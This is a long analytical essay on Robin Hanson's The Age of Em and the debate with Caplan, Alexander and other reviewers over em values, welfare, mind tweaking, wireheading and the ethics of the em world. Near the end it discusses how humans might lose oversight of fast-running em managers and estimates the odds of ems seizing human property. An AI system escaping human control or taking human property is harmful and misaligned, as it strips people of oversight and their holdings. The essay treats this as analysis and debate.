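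If ems abandon the farmers' sexual rules because these no longer serve a purpose, they might abandon the farmers' religion for the same reason. Hanson could answer that religion would still help large groups follow demanding rules. But ems would need religion for this less than a farming village did, because they would have clans liable for their members, reliable records and simulated tests of loyalty.

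### Whether employers would choose robot-like people

Caplan thinks selection would produce a very different em from the one Hanson describes. He asks why employers who can copy a tiny, hand-picked group wouldn't choose the most "robot-like" people, meaning humble workaholics with little personal life who serve without complaint. At Econlib, he called it "silly" to talk about ems' love lives and religiosity.

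Hanson challenged Caplan to test the book on five random pages, and the pages Caplan drew came from the chapters on economics, organization and sociology. Caplan answered many of the claims from his own premise that ems would be like robots. He argued that such ems would be upset by doing a bad job for their human creators, not by life events. They would have no reason to form clans, little personality in a human sense, and no wish to make excuses. He concluded that Hanson was 80% wrong.

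Hanson set aside four of the 23 passages that Caplan had quoted and counted 12 disagreements among the other 19, which made him 63% wrong. Half of those disagreements came from the premise that ems would be robot-like, and without them he would have been about 31% wrong. Hanson had said that the docility of ems didn't matter much for most of the book. That may be true of the chapters on cooling and cities, but docility matters a great deal to what ems would value. Caplan's objections about docility apply to clan loyalty, identity and emotional life.

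Hanson mainly replied that the most productive people alive are the best guide to ems, and that the ones he knows are not remotely robot-like. He asked Caplan to name some who were. He added that workers today accept far more open domination and ranking than most foragers or farmers would have, yet people still understand their ancestors by analogy with themselves. So ems could be somewhat more submissive than modern workers without becoming incomprehensible.

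A reader of Overcoming Bias questioned Caplan's suggestion that employers would favour docile workers because they don't ask for high pay. The suggestion seems to imply that people earn high salaries today because they refuse to work for less, rather than because they are more productive. The argument is even weaker for ems, whose pay would be so low that employers could save little by reducing it. An employer would do better to hire a worker who is 20% more productive but bargains hard over pay.

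Caplan has a stronger point about which jobs matter. Hanson compares ems to billionaires, heads of state and Olympic medallists, which shows how rare they are but not what they are like. Billionaires and heads of state succeed largely by getting other people to work for them. Most ems would be spurs doing tasks of about an hour, and the best person for that may be less ambitious and more obedient. In the Overcoming Bias post *My Questions For Bryan*, Caplan says that Hanson's whole analysis depends on which people get emulated, and that no simple standard theory covers this. He is right that studies of productive workers don't settle that question, though they are better evidence than his example of Stalin's nuclear scientists.

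### Whether today's correlations would survive

Strong selection can turn a weak correlation into a large difference. As an invented example, suppose productivity and some other trait both follow a bell curve and have a correlation of 0.2. The thousand most productive people out of ten billion would average about 5.4 standard deviations above the mean in productivity and about 1.1 above it in the other trait. If the half of humanity above the mean counts as having the trait, about 86% of the clans copied from those thousand people would have it. With a correlation of only 0.1, about 71% would.

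Hanson can therefore make predictions from modest correlations, if they hold among the most extreme people. The same calculation is a problem for Caplan. If docility had a correlation of 0.2 with productivity, only about a tenth of the top clans would be as docile as the most docile 1% of people today. With a correlation of 0.4, fewer than half would be. The chosen clans would vary almost as much in docility as humanity does. For nearly all ems to be robot-like, either docility would have to predict productivity very strongly, or employers would have to select for it directly and give up some talent.

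But the correlations might not hold for such extreme people. Researchers mostly study ordinary workers, and a trait that helps up to a point may do harm beyond it. Agreeableness may make a colleague easier to work with, for example, but too much of it may keep them from ever pointing out a mistake.

A correlation may also exist for reasons that don't apply to ems. If married people do better at work partly because couples share the chores, ems wouldn't get that benefit from marriage, because they never need to clean or cook. If early risers do better because offices open in the morning, an employer who can set the clock in a virtual office has no reason to prefer them. But conscientious people probably do better because they check their work and finish what they start, and employers would value that in an em as much as in a human.

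## Hanson's case that the em world would be good

Even if ems had the values Hanson predicts and approved of their own lives, people today could still judge the em world to be bad. Near the end of The Age of Em, Hanson discusses whether that world would be good, and he claims less than some readers assume.

In his chapter summaries, Hanson writes that people usually judge a distant future by how warm and moral its residents are, and that the em world does well by this standard. He adds that it does well by the utilitarian standard of how many creatures find their lives worth living, because productive people are happier. Each claim supports calling the em world good only for someone who accepts the standard, and Hanson doesn't argue that anyone should.

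In *Choices*, where the book's evaluation begins, he also considers readers who would use neither. People who care only about the near future will give the em era a score of zero. People who care mainly about the very distant future will want to know how the era would influence later ages. He leaves this out, which is a large omission because he guesses that the era will last a year or two by the calendar, and whatever follows might last far longer.

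At Econlib in 2016, Caplan asked Hanson to score the Earth as it is, the em world as described, and an em world that ends in human extinction within a year, on a scale from 0 for hell to 10 for paradise. Hanson stressed in his reply that he had written as "an expert on facts, not on values", so his own values had no bearing on the quality of the book.

Hanson is not quite neutral, though. Replying on Overcoming Bias to the Guardian's review, he wrote that he doesn't "now see the em world as appalling" and would be quite disappointed if seeing it up close changed his mind. The book also recommends speeding up research on cell models, but perhaps only to smooth the transition, because he expects ems to arrive as a surprise if cell models come last.

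Hanson says parents may disown children who reject their values, but should first try hard to see things as the children do. He wants readers to do the same for ems. In a passage that Slate Star Codex quotes, he grants that readers who reject the em future may be staying true to their core values, but he advises them first to look at what ems enjoy and take pride in, and to listen to what ems would say against the present. A reader could do all of this and still oppose the em world without contradicting him.

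### Warm and moral people

Hanson's claim about warmth relies on *Collective futures* (Bain, Hornsey and colleagues, 2013), a psychology paper reporting eight studies with 595 participants in total. Participants imagined society in 2050 after some change. In three studies the change was success against climate change, looser abortion laws or legal marijuana, and in the other five a religious group had become more powerful. Participants rated how that society would differ from today's in its problems, its development, and its people's character and values. The researchers then compared these predictions with the participants' present attitudes, such as whether they would vote for a Muslim politician.

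Once the researchers controlled for the other dimensions, only benevolence, meaning the warmth and morality of future people, was consistently linked to present attitudes. In results Hanson quotes in the Overcoming Bias post *What About The Future Matters?*, people were somewhat more likely to support a change if they thought it would reduce crime, poverty or disease, but this link disappeared after the researchers controlled for benevolence. Expected progress in science and education was significantly linked to support in only one study. In Raw Story's *Scientists find visions of a benevolent future society motivate reform* (2013), however, Bain said that technology mattered to people thinking about climate change, and crime to people thinking about marijuana.

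The survey results don't support the conclusion in Hanson's book that most respondents "cared little" about future pleasure, wealth, poverty, freedom or disease. Suppose a hundred people all badly want less poverty, but nearly all of them expect legal marijuana to leave poverty unchanged. Half expect it to make people kinder, half expect it to make them ruder, and they vote accordingly. Their forecasts about kindness would predict their votes almost perfectly, and their forecasts about poverty would predict nothing, even though they all care about it.

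Hanson also includes population among the things people cared little about. But the measures listed in his blog post do not cover population size, which his utilitarian argument depends on.

Support could also affect how much benevolence people expect. Someone who dislikes a religious group will probably oppose its politicians and predict that people would be colder if the group gained power. Raw Story calls the eight studies experiments, but the result Hanson uses is a correlation.

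Hanson himself wasn't happy with the statistics, and he called the result "pretty sad", because future people will care about many things besides how nice they are. His explanation is that people think about the distant future abstractly, and that abstract opinions largely serve to make a good impression. By stressing whether future people follow social norms, people today show their own respect for those norms. If he is right, the participants' answers reflect what they want to be seen caring about, which may differ from what they care about and from what matters. So his argument challenges only readers who already judge other futures by warmth, since they would have to explain why they judge ems differently.

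It is also unclear whether ems would score so well. Hanson expects most of them to be older and therefore more trusting and agreeable, and less likely to lie or commit crimes. But he also expects them to behave like people who get and keep power today, who promote themselves more, flatter their bosses more and criticise them less. Bain and colleagues counted sincerity as part of morality, so more flattery should lower the score.

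Many readers will expect the em world to be cold before they learn what Hanson predicts about ems' character. *Lay people expect social modernization will bring more societal well-being* (2024) describes earlier research in which people expected their societies to become more competent but less warm and moral. A 2025 review, *Collective future thinking in cultural dynamics*, reports that people often expect human powers to grow and communities to weaken unless those communities act to prevent their decline. Fernando, O'Brien and colleagues found in *Greens or space invaders* that people see "green" utopias as warm, while science-fiction utopias motivate them little even when they rate them well. A city of fast, tireless workers in tiny racks of hardware fits the colder picture. Hanson's predictions about ems' character give these readers a reason to reconsider, if they find the predictions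 believable.

### Comfort and happy workers

Hanson's welfare argument begins with the claim that ems would not suffer hunger, pain or sickness. This would be a real gain over nearly every subsistence society in history, but it only removes sources of misery. To show that ems' lives would be good, he relies on the claim that productive people are happier.

If the correlation between happiness and productivity is 0.2, the thousand most productive people would on average be about 1.1 standard deviations happier than the mean, or happier than about 86% of humanity. Their copies would inherit any traits of temperament that make them happier.

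But part of the correlation probably exists because productive people earn more, are more admired, and have more say over what they work on. An em earns little more than its running costs, and its colleagues are all as talented as it is. If half of the advantage came from these rewards and they all vanished, the founders' copies would be about 0.54 standard deviations above the mean, happier than about 70% of humanity. This estimate leaves out any new sources of unhappiness in em life, which might be small or very large.

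The fact that most humans who ever lived earned subsistence wages doesn't show that ems would be content with them. Our World in Data's *What do poor people think about poverty?* (2017) reports that survey answers contradict the romantic idea that very poor people enjoy life as much as richer people. Hanson's case doesn't depend on that idea, because he expects ems to escape the hunger and disease that made poverty so painful. But the surveys can't show how much of the pain comes from other parts of being poor, such as insecurity and a lack of choices. Ems would face plenty of both, because an employer could replace any of them with a copy of a better worker.

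All of this assumes that ems feel something. In a comment at Econlib, Hanson told a critic that horror at ems makes sense only to someone who thinks that creatures made of the wrong atoms can't be conscious or have moral value. He overstated his case, because a person who is sure that ems are conscious may be horrified for that reason, if she thinks that their lives would be bad or that ending an hour-old copy kills someone.

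### Adding up the lives

On the *total view* in population ethics, an outcome is better the larger its sum of welfare, so a large number of modest lives can outweigh a smaller number of better ones. As an invented example, if ten billion people each have a welfare of 10 and a trillion ems each have a welfare of 1, where zero is a life barely worth living, the people's welfare adds up to 100 billion and the ems' to 1,000 billion. On this view, the em world is ten times as good.

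A *critical-level view* counts only welfare above some level, say 2, in a life's favour, and counts a life below that level against the world. Each person then contributes 8 and each em contributes −1. A gentler version ignores welfare below 2 but subtracts nothing for it.

Humans wouldn't disappear when ems arrived, at least in Hanson's main scenario, so it may be fairer to compare a world of humans alone with a world of humans and ems.

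| How to count | Humans alone | Ems alone | Humans and ems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of all welfare | 100 billion | 1,000 billion | 1,100 billion |
| Welfare above 2, with lower lives subtracted | 80 billion | −1,000 billion | −920 billion |
| Welfare above 2, with lower lives ignored | 80 billion | 0 | 80 billion |
| Average welfare | 10 | 1 | about 1.1 |
| Number of lives worth living | 10 billion | 1,000 billion | 1,010 billion |

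The ems win on the total view but lose if only welfare above a critical level of 2 counts. If we compare the humans alone with the ems alone, any critical level above about 0.91 is enough for the ems to lose.

People adopt a critical level to avoid the repugnant conclusion, which Hughes had raised against Hanson in 2007. But a level of 2 implies that adding a trillion ems who are all glad to exist makes the world worse, as would adding most of the humans who ever lived, if their lives were no better than the ems'. A defender can reply that a life may be worth continuing even though it wasn't worth starting. On that view, an em may be right to want to go on living, but her wish doesn't show that creating her was good.

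Hanson's own standard, in the last row, is the number of creatures who find their lives worth living. It gives the same result for a trillion ems at welfare 1 as for a trillion at welfare 10, so it doesn't measure how good the lives are. It also requires deciding what counts as one creature. An em who sends out a thousand spurs each morning might count as one creature or as a thousand new ones a day.

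This affects the other methods unequally. Adding up welfare hour by hour gives the same sum however one divides the hours into lives, but applying a critical level to whole lives does not. If a good human life of 80 years has a welfare of 10, an equally pleasant hour has a welfare of about 0.000014, and a spur that lives for an hour would need that hour to be about 140,000 times better to reach the critical level of 2. If the spur is instead treated as part of its original's long life, as Hanson expects ems to do, the same hour counts in full. With a critical level, the total therefore depends greatly on whether a spur's end counts as a death or as the loss of a few memories.

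In his Slate Star Codex review, Scott Alexander granted that it is hard to object on utilitarian grounds to an em era in which everyone really is happy with endless work. This concession depends heavily on the word "everyone". Suppose 1% of the trillion ems are stolen copies that thieves torture, each with a welfare of −100, and the other 990 billion ems each have a welfare of 1. Total welfare is then −10 billion, yet Hanson's claim that it would seem good to *most* ems to be an em could still be true. He expects ems to guard carefully against mind theft, so 1% may be far too high, but even on the total view the result depends on the worst lives as well as the typical one.

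### What the ancestors would have thought

Hanson also answers readers who recoil from the em world. He says the lives of ems would differ from present lives about as much as present lives differ from those of farmers and foragers. A farmer of a thousand years ago might have been appalled to learn that his descendants would rarely pray, would have one or two children and would pay strangers to look after their parents. Most people who live this way don't think his horror shows that their lives are bad, so they can hardly treat their own horror at ems as proof that em lives would be bad.

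The comparison does establish that much, and Alexander accepted it. But it only removes one reason for condemning the em world and gives no reason to approve of it, because people would also be horrified by a future that really was terrible. If someone forecast that our distant descendants would bring back chattel slavery and be proud of it, Hanson's comparison would apply equally well, and hardly anyone would take it as a defence of slavery.

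It also matters why the farmer objected. He might have believed that God would punish an impious village with a failed harvest, in which case better information would have changed his mind. Or he might have valued a life among his kin and foreseen, correctly, that his descendants would live far from theirs. Objections to ems differ in the same way. Hanson's advice to look closely would help a reader who mistakenly imagines ems as cold and hungry, but it may only strengthen the objection of a reader who understands the scenario well enough and thinks a life should contain much more than work.

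The change from foraging to farming is an awkward precedent for Hanson. On his own account, ems would move back towards farmer values, and farming brought longer hours, more war and disease, and more hierarchy. A forager who had foreseen these effects and hated them might have been right about what ordinary life would be like for thousands of years. Hanson could answer that farming supported many more people and eventually led to industry. That may be a good defence of farming, but it depends on the number of lives and the later benefits. The resemblance between eras doesn't strengthen it.

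If people's horror at other eras is unreliable because they absorb the values of their own, so is their approval of their own era. Ems who said it was good to be an em would be judging by em values, and employers would also have chosen them partly for their willingness to live that way.

### How much contentment proves

In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the social theorist Jon Elster uses the term *adaptive preferences* for wants that shrink to fit what a person can get. In the fable behind the title, a fox who can't reach some grapes decides that they are sour. This change happens without his choosing or noticing it, and Elster contrasts it with deliberately training oneself to want what one has. He also observes that adaptive preferences tend to reverse when the missing options return.

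The economist Amartya Sen argued in *On Ethics and Economics* (1987) that people who have been deprived for a long time learn to take pleasure in small mercies. Anyone who measures their welfare by how satisfied they feel will therefore underestimate what they lack.

Hanson has a good reply, which is that selection works differently from adaptation. The fox in the fable changed his mind about the grapes because he couldn't get them. A surgeon who works eighty hours a week, though rich enough to stop, does so because she prefers operating. If she volunteers for scanning, her copies inherit a love of work that she formed with every other option open to her. By Elster's standard, that preference is sounder than most people's, including those of a contented medieval peasant who never saw another way to live.

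Some people will still feel uneasy. In Douglas Adams's novel *The Restaurant at the End of the Universe* (1980), an animal bred to want to be eaten tells the diners so. Its wish is sincere and it never had to give up any other hope, so anyone who objects to the dinner must be objecting to something else, perhaps the breeders' reason for creating the wish or the kind of life it leads to. Similarly, employers would copy the surgeon because her love of work is profitable, and a critic can hold that this is a bad reason to fill a world with people like her, however glad they are to exist.

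Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum would ask what people can do and be, as well as how they feel. Nussbaum's *Women and Human Development* (2000) lists capabilities that she thinks every human life needs, including bodily health, a life of normal length, play, friendship, and some control over one's surroundings. Ems would do better than any past society on health and might do well on friendship. But most would be spurs, who would have no time for play and whose lives would be of normal length only if counted as part of someone else's. Hanson could object that the list was made for humans, who can't be copied, and that ems might reasonably write a different one.

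Selection also affects how much an outsider can learn from what ems say. Suppose someone puts the chance that a certain kind of life goes well at 50%. Among ordinary people, 80% of those whose lives go well say that life is good, and so do 20% of those whose lives go badly. Hearing one of them say it should raise the chance to 80%. But if employers copy only people who will say that life is good almost regardless of how it goes, so that the figures are 99% and 95%, hearing the same words should raise the chance only from 50% to 51%.

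How much this matters depends on what welfare is. If a life goes well when it feels good, and the ems sincerely feel good, then selection has filled the world with people whose lives go well, whatever the cause of their feelings. But employers might not be selecting for the feeling. They can see who works hard and doesn't complain, and some uncomplaining people are unhappy. If a good life also requires things a person might not miss, such as time for her children or a chance to do something other than her job, then an em's contentment is only part of the evidence about how well her life goes.

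Ems could test some of this in a way that humans can't. In *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011), the philosopher Serene Khader argues that a person's preferences are worrying when they conflict with her basic flourishing, she formed them in bad conditions, and she would probably give them up in better ones. With humans, we have to guess what a person would want in better conditions. A clan could give a hundred copies of one worker a comfortable income and a subjective year off, then offer them their old job back. If ninety returned, that would be strong evidence that the worker wants the life she has, whereas if only ten did, her satisfaction at work had mostly come from having no alternative.

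The test would be much less informative once employers began tweaking ems' minds. An em whose employer had removed her interest in leisure would probably go back to work too, but her choice would mainly show that the tweak had worked.

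## Reviewers' verdicts in 2016 and 2017, and Hanson's replies

In June 2016, the month The Age of Em came out, Hanson explained on Overcoming Bias how he wanted critics to judge it. He asked them to imagine giving his task to a large sample of tenured social scientists, who would accept the em scenario and apply simple, widely accepted theories to it. Critics would then estimate how he would rank in that group for the number and accuracy of his forecasts. He was not much interested in how likely they thought the scenario was, or in whether anyone liked it.

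Some reviewers recoiled from the em world, while Caplan thought it would be wonderful for humans. Others admired the analysis but doubted parts of it.

### Horror at the em world

Steven Poole, reviewing the book for the Guardian, called the future it describes "quite horrific for everyone involved" and a "hellish cyberworld". Horgan quotes the Guardian as calling Hanson's vision worthy of Hieronymus Bosch, who painted crowded scenes of hell.

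Poole also attacked the method. He asked what the book's sources were if it was an encyclopedia, and said that nobody can study a future that doesn't exist yet. He found the tone misanthropic because Hanson describes modern people as badly adapted to their environment. Hanson replied on Overcoming Bias that he didn't mind people disliking the em world if they understood it, but that dislike of the world seemed to have become dislike of the analysis. He pointed to the book's 31 pages of references and argued that people build theories to infer things they have no data on, including the future. He also couldn't see how calling recent behaviour maladaptive amounted to hating people.

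Hanson has the better argument in most of these exchanges, because a forecast can be accurate even if what it describes is horrible. For the same reason, though, a sound analysis doesn't show that Poole was wrong to be horrified. Hanson could have challenged the words "for everyone involved", because by his own account most ems would like their lives and humans who own assets would get rich.

The host of the Singularity Weblog podcast called The Age of Em the "best worst book" he had read in a long while. He liked Hanson and his writing but disliked the book's "efficiency utopia", where ems live to work, votes are for sale, the state taxes leisure, and humans have either starved or become tools of their own tools. He argued that technology and economics are only means, and that Hanson had lost sight of what they are for.

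This complaint mistakes a forecast for a proposal. Hanson expects competition to leave only efficient arrangements, whether or not anyone prefers them. The complaint applies better to the book's discussion of institutions. Alexander, in his Slate Star Codex review, calls the book partly a manifesto. Hanson assumes that competition will push future people towards the best institutions, and he describes some that he has promoted for decades, such as prediction markets, where people bet on outcomes and the prices serve as forecasts. Alexander compares this to a 1900 article by the engineer John Watkins, who expected English to drop the letters C, X and Q because they were inefficient. Hanson cites Watkins as a successful forecaster, but Alexander judged only eight of Watkins's 28 predictions even somewhat correct.

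The podcast host also hoped the em world was as unlikely as Hanson's estimate of one in a thousand, but that estimate applies only to the scenario coming true in every detail.

### Scott Alexander and the Ascended Economy

Alexander, a psychiatrist, published his review on 28 May 2016, a few days before the book came out. He recommended it highly and accepted most of Hanson's account of how copying would change work and wages. He expected AI to arrive before ems, but argued that people could be right to resist an em world if one did arise.

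Alexander is infuriated when people approve in advance of whatever their descendants come to value, reasoning that their own ancestors would have been wrong to condemn racial equality or secularism. He thinks they can do this only because they imagine descendants slightly more progressive than themselves. He recalls a science-fiction story about an ordinary future of starships and plenty, except that rape is legal and people regard opposition to it as bigotry. Readers were furious with the author for imagining it. Value drift is worth worrying about only when it violates what people now care about, so someone who refuses to think about such cases hasn't shown that they accept value drift.

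Alexander gives Hanson credit for describing a future that would upset even these people, but he isn't sure whether Hanson deserves credit for not being upset himself. The contented, shallow society in Aldous Huxley's novel *Brave New World* also has low crime, ample food and full employment. Dystopian novels illustrate that people want more than material security. Alexander concedes that his values are "provincial and arbitrary", but they are his, and he asks whether he may defend them whatever the sacrifice.

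Hanson's comparison with our ancestors doesn't refute this defence, because Alexander doesn't claim that his values are better than an em's. But a farmer of a thousand years ago could have defended his way of life in the same words. Alexander would have to grant that the farmer was entitled to fight the modern world, while still being glad that the farmer lost, which is an uncomfortable position but a consistent one. The defence also gives people who don't share Alexander's values no reason to resist the em future. Hanson's book allows readers to reject that future because of their own values, so he and Alexander hardly disagree on this point.

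Alexander then describes an outcome he considers worse, drawing on the writer Nick Land, whom he reads as predicting that economic growth will become civilisation's only purpose. Alexander imagines a company that makes batteries for electric cars. Its inventor wants to improve human life, its workers want to support their families, its chief executive wants a yacht, and a mother drives her child to soccer practice in one of the cars. The company then replaces its workers with robots, its inventor with an algorithm that searches for better designs, and its chief executive with business software. Each change raises its profits. Later, banks that lend only to increase their own value replace the shareholders, and the batteries go into trucks that carry raw materials to other automated factories.

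If every company did this, the economy could keep mining, building and even colonising other planets with nobody left to benefit. Alexander, drawing on Land, calls this the *Ascended Economy*, an economy that keeps growing after every purpose except growth has been removed. He considers it a dystopia, though Land doesn't.

Alexander places the em world between the present and the Ascended Economy. Ems with leisure are closer to the present than ems without it, but he fears that mind tweaks would push ems much further towards the Ascended Economy. Ems have no bodies for a drug to harm, and engineers could limit a drug's effect to one part of the brain. A firm could run randomised trials on thousands of copies and restore any that went wrong. Alexander says he could already suppress someone's sexual desire, a change Hanson predicts, with enough of the antidepressant Paxil, and he expects this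 to happen to ems about ten minutes into the em era.

Two other tweaks worry Alexander more. Stimulants such as Adderall help people concentrate, and their main drawbacks are addiction and damage to health, which would hardly matter to an em that its employer could restore from a backup. Employers would therefore have good reason to keep all their workers on improved stimulants all the time. Alexander mentions a song by Zack Davis about an em who drafts contracts and begins to wonder about philosophy. In Alexander's version, the employer would increase the em's dose instead of ending it.

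His other worry is *wireheading*, or direct stimulation of the brain's reward centres. This now takes costly surgery, but for an em it would take a line of code. Alexander points out that Hanson's book never uses the word. Ems who controlled their own reward centres would have no need for leisure. If their bosses had the controls, ems might never want to think about anything but the task in front of them, which Alexander considers a more abject condition than slavery. Hanson's argument that slavery would save owners little doesn't answer this worry well, because a boss with a reward switch could get better work for the same wage.

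Alexander sees almost no interesting difference between a world of such ems and the Ascended Economy. He can regard that outcome as morally neutral, with some effort to suppress his horror, because its workers would either have no conscious thoughts or be permanently content. Ordinary humans might live in enclaves, a little like the Amish, and be comfortably supported by their investments. He ranks this slightly below a future with a superintelligent AI that is friendly to humans, but calls it "much better than we have any right to expect".

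The ranking depends on the economy leaving the enclaves alone, and Alexander says only that humans should be able to survive it for a while. The ranking also reflects his already low expectations of the future. In a passage that Hanson reprints on Overcoming Bias, Alexander agreed with him that the present is a "dream time", when people can have art, philosophy and love because they are unusually safe from competition that favors those who give such things up. Alexander expected that safety to end as technology advanced.

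### Would a focused em be a better worker?

In *Alexander on Age of Em*, Hanson was delighted with the review. He thought Alexander had accepted nearly everything within the book's main focus and disagreed only about how likely the scenario was and how valuable the resulting civilisation would be. That understates the disagreement, because Alexander expected employers to drug ems until they could not fall in love. If Alexander is right, much of what Hanson predicts about em romance, friendship and religion is wrong, even if all of Hanson's assumptions about the technology are right.

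Hanson attributed Alexander's reaction to a forager's preference for leisure over work, so strong that Alexander couldn't see people focused on their work as human, conscious or morally valuable. He found this ironic, because Alexander has a demanding full-time job and still writes long, careful essays. Hanson thought many copies of Alexander, largely unmodified, would be in demand in an em economy, and he doubted that drugs to improve Alexander's focus would make him substantially more productive.

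But Alexander was objecting to workers who can't think about anything else, which is different from working hard. A surgeon who works eighty hours a week can still wonder whether she should have been a painter. Hanson's point about consciousness is stronger. Someone absorbed in a difficult operation is as conscious as someone lying on a beach, so Alexander needed a better argument for dismissing what focused ems would do with their consciousness.

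Hanson mainly replied that human behaviours exist because they helped our ancestors compete, so an employer would do better to repair and repurpose them than to throw most of them out. He gave several examples. Workers who take breaks are more productive, and this doesn't seem to depend much on their motivation. A wandering mind finds hidden problems and opportunities. People who concentrate on their immediate tasks often lose out to colleagues who build relationships and attend to office politics. Love and sex help people form and maintain relationships.

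The example of breaks doesn't fit Hanson's forecast that many spurs would end after about an hour, before they needed one. The rested originals and ems with long careers would still take breaks, but they would do only a minority of the work.

Mind-wandering is more useful, because most jobs contain problems that nobody has noticed. But an employer with a thousand ems drafting contracts could leave ten untweaked, ask them to look for problems, and keep the other 990 focused. The more copies a firm uses, the easier this division becomes.

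The point about office politics may show only what helps a worker get ahead, since the better politician may win a promotion without the firm gaining anything. Firms do gain when colleagues trust each other, and love or friendship may create that trust. But Hanson expects employers to copy whole teams, so a team could form its bonds once, before being copied, and its short-lived copies would benefit from those bonds without spending any time on them. Hanson's argument therefore gives employers a good reason to preserve full human lives for the ems they copy from, but a much weaker one for the copies.

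Small tweaks could also add up. Suppose fifty of the thousand tweaks Hanson expects each cut the time an em's mind wanders from its work by 5%. No single tweak would make the em seem inhuman, but together they would cut that time by more than 90%. Hanson could reply that employers would stop well before then if mind-wandering were as useful as he thinks.

One reader of Hanson's post argued that finding out would be lucrative, because no company would turn down an em that did the same work with 10% less processing power. Researchers who created one could license it for 5% of its wages and collect that share from a whole industry. Neither Hanson nor Alexander could point to a trial of such tweaks, since nobody has an em to test. But a firm in the em world could run one cheaply, and if more focused ems did better, its competitors would have to adopt them too.

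Reward switches raise a different problem, which Hanson doesn't address in his reply. An employer could make an em's work feel wonderful while leaving its curiosity, friendships and daydreams intact, and the functions Hanson wants to protect wouldn't prevent this. Anyone who thinks welfare is just pleasure would have to call the result very good. Alexander concedes something close to this when he compares a world of generous wireheading to a milder version of converting all matter into pleasure.

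Hanson ended by saying that most of the people we respect and celebrate are workaholics, so he couldn't believe that most of us would find no value in similarly work-focused ems. This is a fair answer to anyone who thinks a life of work is worthless. But much of what people admire in workaholics is what they achieve over decades and what they give up for it, and a spur that lasts an hour has little chance of either. Hanson offered no long-term assurances and thought it reasonable to worry about what might be lost. He claimed only that thoughtless workers would not be the most productive in the early em era his book describes.

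### Caplan's bright future in dark language

Caplan thought Hanson had made a good future sound terrible. Humans become fabulously rich in Hanson's scenario, yet Hanson describes them as "marginalized" and "sidelined". In *What's Wrong in Robin Hanson's The Age of Em*, Caplan wrote that nobody would call subsistence farmers marginalised if they owned 90% of the world's financial assets and housing. He thought robots would dominate humans no more than ordinary workers dominate shareholders.

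In a shorter assessment, *Robin Hanson's The Age of Em*, Caplan called the language "lurid" and the scenario "very bright" for biological humans. He also objected that Hanson says too little about them. He argued that a writer who really had no view on whether ems are conscious would have given humans about half the book, and put their actual share at about 2%.

Hanson replied on Overcoming Bias that six of Caplan's ten objections were mainly about language. He said audiences at his talks had complained that humans would no longer be at the centre of the action, even when they understood that humans might own most of the em world for a while. He had used their words to acknowledge their concern. On how much space he gave to humans, he said that very little happens to them during the em era.

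Caplan had also mocked Hanson's remark that nearly all animals and humans have lived near subsistence. He said no middle-class parent would take comfort in hearing this about their child. Hanson answered that calling the fact "worth remembering" was different from telling people not to worry, and that it wasn't his job to make readers like the em world.

In his next reply, Caplan found it bizarre to say that very little happens to people who become rich and idle almost overnight. He wanted to know how happy they would be, how many children they would have, and what would become of their religion and politics. He also accused Hanson of a *motte-and-bailey*, arguing for a bold claim and retreating to a modest one when challenged. According to Caplan, Hanson routinely presented the em world favourably, then, when someone criticised his arguments, said he was only describing it, and a few days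 later went back to promoting it.

Caplan's optimism depends on ems not being conscious. He grants that if they are, their lives will be hard or even hellish, but he asks why mere simulations would be conscious. On Econlib he said that if ems aren't conscious, the docile slaves he forecasts would be "a great outcome", because humans would be rich and safe, and ems would feel no more pain than paper in a shredder. A reader asked which part of a human mind would have to be left out to make an em that could do everything except feel. Caplan doesn't answer this in his posts, and anyone who accepts Chalmers's argument about replacing neurons one at a time will think there is no such part.

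Caplan's verdict requires him to be nearly certain that ems are not conscious. Suppose there are ten billion rich humans and a trillion enslaved ems, and the chance that ems are conscious is 10%. The expected number of conscious slaves is then 100 billion, or ten for every human. That number would be smaller than the number of humans only if the chance were below 1%.

Caplan also explained why he expected terror to work better on ems than it had on human slaves. An owner who doesn't know what his slaves can do wastes punishments. If he threatens to execute everyone who produces less than the top tenth, for example, he has to kill 90% of them. An owner who had tested a few copies of an em would know what to demand of the rest.

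Peter McCluskey, who writes the blog Bayesian Investor, objected in the comments on Econlib that owners would know much less than this. A human's daily check on ordinary em workers would come about once every three or four years of their time, which he compared to a shipowner's control over sailors on the longest voyages of a few centuries ago. Top em managers might work for millennia between checks. A firm under close human control would be too slow to compete with one that gave its managers more discretion. McCluskey's point doesn't rule out slavery, since em managers could supervise em slaves at their own speed, but it does make it harder for humans to remain in charge, and Caplan's bright future depends on their doing so.

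The two economists also disagreed about how much sympathy humans would feel for ems. Caplan (2016) graded Hanson's attempt to restate his position and confirmed that he sees sympathy as a huge influence on how societies turn out, even between strangers. He expected people to treat ems worse than other mammals, and more like characters in video games. He cited as evidence episodes of The Twilight Zone in which attitudes change as soon as people learn that someone is a machine inside. A reader replied that fiction is extremely weak evidence, and described a story in which a human is racked with guilt for hurting a small robot built to shriek and bleed. Ems could also argue, plead and write to their representatives.

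If ems are not docile, Caplan's forecast reverses. He calculated that even if each generation of ems had only a 0.5% chance of seizing human property, the chance over one human year would be about 40%, because ems would live through millennia in that time. A 40% chance requires about a hundred generations a year. A typical em experiences a thousand years in a calendar year, which is 40 generations of 25 years each, so the risk is about 18%. If a generation is the subjective century that Hanson thinks an em could work, the risk is about 5%. If generations last 25 years but the chance per generation is 2%, the risk is about 55%.

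Hanson replied that he had offered a "reasonable hope", not a guarantee. Caplan asked whether his calculation was wrong and, if so, why. The calculation treats each generation's outcome as independent of the others. This assumption favours neither side, because ems might grow more used to sharing laws with humans or, as Caplan expected, come to see humans as strangers.

Hanson and Caplan's disagreement is clearest in the scores out of 10 that Hanson gave to possible futures at Caplan's request, published on Econlib. He gave 2 to a future in which humans never build any form of AI and eventually die out naturally, 5 to one that reaches the em stage, and 4.9 to one that reaches the em stage but loses all biological humans a year later. Caplan said that human extinction would be the worst thing that had ever happened, and that an infinite population of ems would not make up for it. Hanson objected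 that he was far from indifferent to human extinction, because a fall from 5 to 4.9 is a huge harm if the total value of the future is huge.

Both descriptions fit Hanson's scores, in which reaching the em stage adds three points and losing all biological humans subtracts 0.1. He would therefore rate an em world that was certain to kill every biological human far above a human future without AI. This ranking follows if ems are our descendants as fully as biological children are, but Caplan counts only biological humans as descendants.

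Caplan did answer the question Hanson had wanted critics to answer. He put Hanson at the 20th percentile for accuracy, mainly because they disagreed about whether ems would be docile.

By July, Hanson thought the dispute came from a deeper fear that competition tends towards hell unless something holds it back. He had expected this fear from non-economists such as Alexander, but was surprised that Caplan, a libertarian economist, shared it. Caplan did expect competition to produce slaves unless sympathy prevented it, but he would not call this hell if the slaves felt nothing. Alexander worried about what ems might lose even if they never suffered.

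### Mixed readings

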